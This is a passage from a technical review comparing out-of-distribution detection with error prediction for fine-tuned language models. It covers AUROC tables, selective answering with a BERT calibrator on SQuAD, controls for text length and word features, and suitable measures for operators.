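| LoRA with Bayesian weights | total entropy | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| LoRA with Bayesian weights | mutual information | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Small-space LoRA | total entropy | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Small-space LoRA with Bayesian weights | total entropy | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Small-space LoRA with Bayesian weights | mutual information | 0.58 | 0.64 |

For the new method in the last two rows, mutual information is a much weaker score than total entropy. The histograms show the widest separation in the part of the entropy attributed to noise in the data, the opposite of what the usual interpretation predicts. The paper gives no AUROC for that part alone. One possible explanation is that all the sampled models give similarly uncertain predictions for an unfamiliar sentence. Each prediction then has high entropy, but the predictions don't differ between models,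 so the uncertainty is counted as noise.

Dubovik and colleagues credit both Bayesian learning and the small space for detection, but the AUROCs give more support for the small space. Adding Bayesian weights lowered the AUROC in three of four comparisons, including from 0.84 to 0.74 for the small-space method on SST-2. They used several seeds but don't state how many or give a spread for the AUROCs, so the gain from 0.70 to 0.73 on MRPC could be chance.

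The experiment also shows why high entropy on OOD texts is not enough to detect them. The two Bayesian methods had nearly the same average entropy on SST-2, 0.43 and 0.42, but their AUROCs were 0.48 and 0.74, so the first method must also have been uncertain about many CoLA sentences. Dubovik and colleagues also tested Llama2-7B on OBQA and ARC, but only for accuracy and calibration. The prior-matching experiments by Kuśmierczyk and colleagues used only mutual information, so they don't show whether total entropy would have separated those texts better.

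### Controls for surface features

In a test by Zhang and colleagues, raw likelihood clearly followed text length. With newsgroup posts as the ID set and SST-2 as the OOD set, Llama2-7B had an AUROC of 0.008, because newsgroup posts are much longer and multiplying more probabilities gives a smaller number. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.992, so text length probably separates the sets almost perfectly.

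Their likelihood ratio had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same pair, but this effect may have influenced it too. If fine-tuning raised the log-likelihood of every token by 0.1, a 300-token post would have a log ratio of 30 and a 20-token review a log ratio of 2, regardless of their content. Dividing by the number of tokens would give 0.1 for both, so reporting the AUROC with and without this division would be a simple check.

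A stronger control is a classifier that uses the words but not the language model. Zhang and colleagues list results for two such classifiers on four spam collections. Both naive Bayes and logistic regression, simple methods that usually classify text from word counts, were trained on spam and ordinary messages. Naive Bayes had AUROCs of 0.971 to 1.000, and logistic regression had 0.985 to 1.000. The likelihood ratio from Llama2-7B, fine-tuned without spam, had AUROCs of 0.866 to 0.991. The comparison is unequal because the simple classifiers were trained on spam, but it shows that word choice alone can nearly separate two sets of messages.

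None of the question-answering experiments in this section includes such a control, though some results suggest they need one. The question score separated PIQA from all four ID sets with an AUROC of at least 0.924, although it fell below 0.4 on both other OOD sets for the mathematical and legal models. Something about PIQA's wording probably makes it easy to recognise, regardless of what the model has learned.

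For OBQA and ARC, a tester could train a logistic regression on word counts from the two training sets and measure its AUROC on the test questions. A second classifier could use only length, punctuation, negation words and digits. If the second classifier did well, the benchmarks would differ in form, and a high AUROC from the language model would be weak evidence that the subject was unfamiliar to it. If only the word-count classifier did well, the result would be harder to interpret, since words such as "polynomial" indicate a real change of subject.

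Neither classifier would show whether the language model's score uses the same features. To find out, the tester could compare only ID and OOD questions that the classifier rates about equally likely to come from OBQA. For example, if the tester compared short questions only with short ones and long questions only with long ones, the AUROC of the earlier score that recorded only whether a question was short would fall from 0.75 to 0.5. A detector that kept most of its AUROC after matching would be responding to features other than those the classifier uses. This test doesn't work when the two benchmarks are so different that hardly any questions can be matched.

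### How far the ranking depends on the pair

In the twelve pairs in Zhang and colleagues' table, the ranking of the four likelihood ratios depends more on the ID set the model was fine-tuned on than on the OOD set. When the ratios are ranked within each row, the average rank correlation between rows is 0.70 if they share an ID set but have different OOD sets, and −0.41 if they share an OOD set but have different models. With BoolQ as the OOD set, for example, the order of the scores for the PubMedQA model is almost the reverse of the order for the MATH model.

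Each correlation is crude because it compares only four scores. The ID set also changes with the model, so the averages cannot separate their effects. The averages do suggest that results from one fine-tuned model carry over better to another OOD set than to another model. The OBQA comparisons mostly vary the OOD set, so they leave the larger source of disagreement, the change of model and ID set, untested.

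The choice of OOD set still matters, especially whether the shift is near or far. In the medical experiment, with the same model and ID questions, last-layer distance did as well as any other score on law questions but worse than chance on anatomy. Testing only on far sets would have given no reason to prefer the LoRA embedding.

Some rankings are more stable. Cosine similarity beat maximum probability on all four of Liu and colleagues' ID sets, with near and far OOD data, before and after fine-tuning. It is therefore a reasonable score to try on OBQA. However, those tasks were all text classification, and the medical results show that distance-based scores can fail on exam questions from a neighbouring subject. A tester could use the models McNamara has already trained to check whether cosine similarity separates OBQA from ARC better than answer confidence does.

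## Tests of whether detection predicts wrong answers

A score that separates OBQA from ARC predicts which dataset a question came from. Software that withholds wrong answers needs a score that predicts whether the model's answer is right, and testing such a score requires labeling each answer as right or wrong.

### Two AUROCs from the same scores

In selective answering, the system answers a question only if the question's score reaches a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A lower threshold gives more coverage and usually more risk. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold.

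Take the six maximum probabilities used earlier and suppose that the model answered three of the questions correctly:

| Maximum probability | Source | Answer | Coverage at this threshold | Risk at this threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | ID | right | 1/6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | OOD | right | 2/6 | 0 |
| 0.80 | ID | wrong | 3/6 | 1/3 |
| 0.55 | ID | right | 5/6 | 2/5 |
| 0.55 | OOD | wrong | 5/6 | 2/5 |
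| 0.40 | OOD | wrong | 6/6 | 1/2 |

The AUROC for benchmark detection, which compares ID with OOD questions, is still 0.722. The AUROC for error detection is the probability that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one. Here it is 7.5/9, or 0.833. If the model had answered a different three questions correctly, only the AUROC for error detection could have changed.

The area under the risk-coverage curve averages risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Unlike the AUROC, it depends on the model's accuracy. If the overall error rate is *r*, random scores give an area of about *r*, and a perfect ordering gives the minimum, *r* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *r*). The minimum is 0.094 for an error rate of 40% and 0.005 for one of 10%. A more accurate model can therefore have a smaller area even if its score ranks errors less well. Coverage at a required accuracy is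 easier to interpret. An example is the share of questions the model can answer if 80% of its answers must be right.

### A hypothetical mixture of 1,000 questions

Suppose that half of 1,000 questions are in-distribution (ID), and the model answers 88% of those correctly. If a detector perfectly separates ID from out-of-distribution (OOD) questions and the model abstains on all 500 OOD questions, coverage falls to 50%. The effect on accuracy depends on how well the model would have answered the OOD questions.

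| | OOD accuracy 92% | OOD accuracy 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the model answers everything | 90% | 64% |
| Accuracy after declining every OOD question | 88% | 88% |
| Right answers lost | 460 | 200 |
| Wrong answers avoided | 40 | 300 |
| AUROC for benchmark detection | 1 | 1 |
| AUROC for error detection | 0.444 | 0.760 |

In the first case, declining 500 questions at random would have been better, because accuracy would have stayed at about 90%. A perfect error detector would decline only the 100 questions the model gets wrong, but by the accuracy-gap formula its AUROC for benchmark detection would be 0.48. In general, if a share *w* of the questions is OOD, declining them all changes accuracy by *w*(*a* − *b*), where *a* is the ID accuracy and *b* is the OOD accuracy.

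The 0.760 in the second case could mislead a tester. The detector gives every question from the same benchmark the same score, so it cannot tell right from wrong answers within either benchmark. Its AUROC is above 0.5 only because accuracy differs between the two benchmarks. A tester could discover this by computing the AUROC for error detection on the ID and OOD sets separately, as well as on the mixture.

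Both cases resemble published results. The Qwen2.5-7B models that Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned on OBQA answered ARC-Easy more accurately than OBQA. In *C-LoRA* (2025), a model fine-tuned on OBQA correctly answered 65% of ARC-Challenge questions, 41% of the chemistry questions and 31% of the physics questions.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right, and the ideal monitor as one that rejects all other inputs. Which inputs the monitor should reject therefore depends on the model. A stronger model may correctly answer a question that Llama2-7B gets wrong, but the benchmark's label for that question, in-distribution or out-of-distribution, is the same for both models.

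### Selective answering with BERT

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT-base on SQuAD, where the answer to each question is a span of text in a Wikipedia passage. They tested it on a mixture of 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 questions from one of five other datasets, which represented questions the developer could not foresee. The developer also had 2,000 questions from one of the other four datasets. They averaged the results over all 20 ways of choosing the unknown and the known dataset. BERT answered 81% of SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% of those from the other datasets.

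Their main proposal is a calibrator, a separate model that predicts whether BERT's answer is right. It is a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and its inputs are the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions that BERT had not trained on and 1,600 from the known dataset, and tuned its settings on another 400 of each.

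They also trained an outlier detector with the same design, inputs and training questions, but labeled each question by whether it came from SQuAD rather than whether BERT answered it correctly.

| Score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier detector | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| Maximum probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Maximum probability, with BERT also trained on the known dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
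| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on both datasets | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect error detector | 74.9% | 66.6% |

When the detector was trained to predict which dataset a question came from, instead of whether BERT's answer was correct, its coverage at 80% accuracy fell by 18 points and it did worse than BERT's own maximum probability. Part of the drop may come from failing to recognise questions from the unknown dataset. But even a detector that always identified the dataset correctly, and ranked questions at random within each one, would cover only about 51% of questions at 80% accuracy, given BERT's accuracy on each dataset. It could not reach 90% accuracy at any useful coverage, because BERT gets only 81% of SQuAD questions right.

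Maximum probability does poorly on the mixture because the same value corresponds to different accuracy in different datasets. At a maximum probability of 0.6, BERT was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the other datasets. A single threshold therefore accepts too many OOD questions. When all the test questions came from SQuAD, or all from another dataset, the calibrator had almost no advantage over maximum probability. Llama2-7B had larger calibration errors on MMLU than on OBQA, which suggests that it would have the same problem with a mixture of the two.

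Information about a question's origin can still help correct the confidence score. Passage length differs greatly between the datasets, and removing it from the calibrator lowered coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%. Removing the five probabilities instead lowered coverage to 24.6%, which suggests that origin is a poor substitute for confidence.

The calibrator helped most when the known and unknown datasets were similar. It helped when TriviaQA was the known dataset and SearchQA the unknown one, and also when they were swapped. Both datasets use snippets from web pages. No known dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

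SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that look like those in the original SQuAD but whose passages do not contain an answer. A model trained on the original SQuAD answers all of them incorrectly. When Kamath and colleagues used the calibrator to identify these questions, it scored 54.0%, compared with 48.9% for always choosing the more common class.

The labels that mark answers as right or wrong can also be mistaken. With NewsQA as the known dataset and TriviaQA as the unknown one, Kamath and colleagues inspected 100 of the calibrator's most confident mistakes. In 62 of them, BERT had given an acceptable alternative or a slightly different span of text. Multiple-choice questions largely avoid this problem because scoring them only requires comparing letters.

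### Uncertainty and unfamiliarity

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Li and colleagues (not the group behind IB-EDL), gives a general reason why benchmark detection and error detection diverge. Its argument that uncertainty about the label differs from uncertainty about the source has four steps:

1. A classifier needs to learn only the features that distinguish its training classes.
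2. An unfamiliar input can therefore get a confident answer. A small network trained on cars and trucks was about as confident on pictures of dogs as on pictures of trucks.
3. A familiar input can be ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show more than one of the labelled objects, and confidence scores separated these from photographs of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.
4. More training data does not fix this. As data accumulate, a model's uncertainty about its own weights shrinks towards zero, but unfamiliar inputs still exist.

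Distances between hidden states have a similar problem. A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs hidden states similar to those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

The fourth step is the least convincing for fine-tuned language models. It relies on behavior in the limit of unlimited data, and the demonstration fits only a final linear layer for three classes. A model with millions of LoRA weights and about 5,000 training questions is far from that limit, so many directions in its weights are poorly constrained.

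The paper's only language test uses BART, an older language model, trained on MultiNLI to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of four confidence scores, a threshold that accepted 95% of MultiNLI examples also accepted between 95.0% and 95.7% of examples from SNLI, a collection based on image captions. The scores therefore distinguished the two datasets no better than chance, but SNLI has the same task and the same three labels. If BART answered most SNLI examples correctly, accepting them was the right decision for software meant only to avoid errors.

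The other OOD set was QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The paper's text gives acceptance rates above 92%, but its table lists 82.6% to 88.4%. QNLI is a better example of failure because its labels don't match those BART learned, though the table doesn't show how often BART's answers were wrong.

The image results also overstate the problem for multiple-choice questions. A confident answer to a picture from a new class is always wrong, but a confident answer to an unfamiliar question may be right. Pretraining weakens the first step, because a language model has learned far more features than the fine-tuning task needs. Li and colleagues found that broad pretraining generally improves detection, especially when the pretraining data include images like those in the OOD set. The distance scores that almost perfectly separated medical questions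 from law questions are consistent with this finding.

The second and third steps apply directly to language models. For example, McNamara's Qwen3.5-9B models were more confident on ARC-Easy than on OBQA. Their confidence failed to identify the benchmark, but it might still rank right answers above wrong ones well. The distinction between detecting the benchmark and predicting wrong answers therefore applies to fine-tuned language models, but the failure rates measured on images do not.

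### Evidence from newer models

Few experiments seem to report both AUROCs for the same fine-tuned language model under shift. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) come close in *SHIFT-JEV*, although they measure error detection by selective risk. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on four tasks, including ARC-Challenge, with three seeds each. They tested the models in ten shifted environments, such as MMLU and a set of bank customers' requests with 77 possible intents.

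Their risk score is a logistic regression that predicts errors, much like the BERT calibrator. Its inputs include entropy, maximum probability, the gap between the two most likely options, the number of options and the probability the model gives to valid answer labels. They trained it on questions from the original tasks and from two other datasets that stood in for unknown shifts.

The distance between an input's hidden state and those of familiar inputs was left out. A regression trained on the two stand-in datasets learned that distant inputs were likely to be wrong. This held for the requests with many intents, but not for an easy dataset with new classes, nor for knowledge questions that resembled the training data and still got confident wrong answers. One test removes the correct option from familiar questions, so every answer is wrong. The distance is calculated from the question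 text without the options, so removing an option doesn't change it.

Saeed and colleagues choose a threshold by starting with a strict one and loosening it as long as the upper confidence limit on the error rate among answered questions, at 90% confidence, stays below 10%. If the software answers 100 calibration questions at some threshold, that threshold passes only if at most five answers are wrong. The procedure guarantees an error rate below 10%, at the same confidence level, only if later questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions, so on new shifts they counted how often the error rate exceeded 10%. It did so in 3 to 5 of 27 tests with their risk score and in 5 to 15 when the same procedure used maximum probability. Using distance to choose between thresholds changed little.

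Studies of other kinds of model also find that the best score depends on the task. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) reports that mutual information detected OOD images best when CIFAR-10 was the ID set, but that the best measure for selective prediction was one based on the same loss as the task. If all wrong answers are equally bad, this result would favour a measure based on the error rate over mutual information, which is based on log loss.

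*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) divides a model's uncertainty into contributions from the separate classes. Focusing on the classes where errors matter most improved selective prediction, but OOD detection worked better with the sum over all classes. In one image test, the AUROC was 0.537 to 0.683 for the separate contributions and 0.735 for their sum.

*Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025), a study of fetal ultrasound, comes closest to finding that better OOD detectors are worse at predicting wrong answers. Models trained to recognise which scanner had taken an image were consistently the best OOD detectors. But their uncertainty was less useful for deciding when to withhold a prediction about the image's anatomical plane than the uncertainty of models trained to classify the plane.

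These are not language models, so the differences may be larger or smaller in language models. Even so, the differences are a reason not to assume that the detector with the best benchmark score in an OBQA comparison would also prevent the most errors.

### When to flag a question the model gets right

Flagging an unfamiliar question can be useful even if the model's answer is right, because the operator usually doesn't know it's right. The operator can measure accuracy on held-out OBQA questions, which have labels, but new kinds of questions arrive without them. In the hypothetical mixture, declining OOD questions was a mistake if the model's accuracy on them was 92% and a large improvement if it was 40%, but an operator would not know which case applied. To find out, the operator could use a detector to collect 50 of the new questions and have a person mark the model's answers. The standard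 error of the measured accuracy would be about 4 points in the first case and 7 in the second, small enough to tell the cases apart.

In safety engineering, the people who approve a system specify the conditions under which it should operate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats OOD detection as a way to notice when those conditions no longer hold. Outside those conditions, a right answer may be luck, and the tests used to approve the system provide no evidence that the next answer will be right.

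Some questions are also outside a model's intended scope, whether or not it can answer them. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) includes a definition that covers inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". A school may want its science-tutoring model to decline questions about contract law, even if the model would answer most of them correctly.

This reply to Li and colleagues is sound, but it doesn't show that every high AUROC between two benchmarks is useful. A detector that flags long questions doesn't help a reviewer who wants to see new subjects. Li and colleagues make a related point with a collection of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. A model of how often each breed occurs would rate a typical dog as far more unusual than a typical cat, which doesn't help someone looking for other animals. The operator has to decide which differences matter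 and choose OOD sets that represent them.

Training a model to detect unfamiliar inputs can also make it less accurate. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to be uncertain on a set of outliers. This training improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered or differently sourced pictures of familiar classes, which the classifier should have been able to recognise.

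An operator who only wants to know whether the incoming questions have changed may not need a score for each one. Saeed and colleagues counted the model's predicted labels in windows of 50 inputs and compared the counts with the labels' usual frequencies. This test detected 95% to 99% of the shifts in how often each label was correct. Detectors based on confidence and hidden states missed these shifts, in which every individual input can be familiar.

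| Purpose | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Withhold wrong answers | coverage at the required accuracy, on a realistic mixture of questions |
| Compare how well scores rank errors from one model | AUROC for right against wrong answers, on each set and on the mixture |
| Decline forbidden subjects | share of forbidden questions caught and permitted ones declined, at one fixed threshold |
| Choose questions for labelling and retraining | accuracy gained for a given number of labelled questions |
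| Notice a change in the incoming questions | share of changes detected and time to detection, at a fixed rate of false alarms |

The AUROC for benchmark detection can help compare scores for the last three purposes before an operator chooses a threshold or a labelling budget. The ultrasound study likewise recommends prioritising OOD detection for deciding when a model needs retraining.

Software may have to both avoid errors and decline forbidden subjects. *TrustLoRA* (2025) evaluates these two goals together. It counts every input from a new class as a failure that the system should reject, but counts an altered input from a familiar class only when the model gets it wrong. By the same standard, a science tutor should flag every law question and any science question it would answer incorrectly, whichever benchmark the science question came from.
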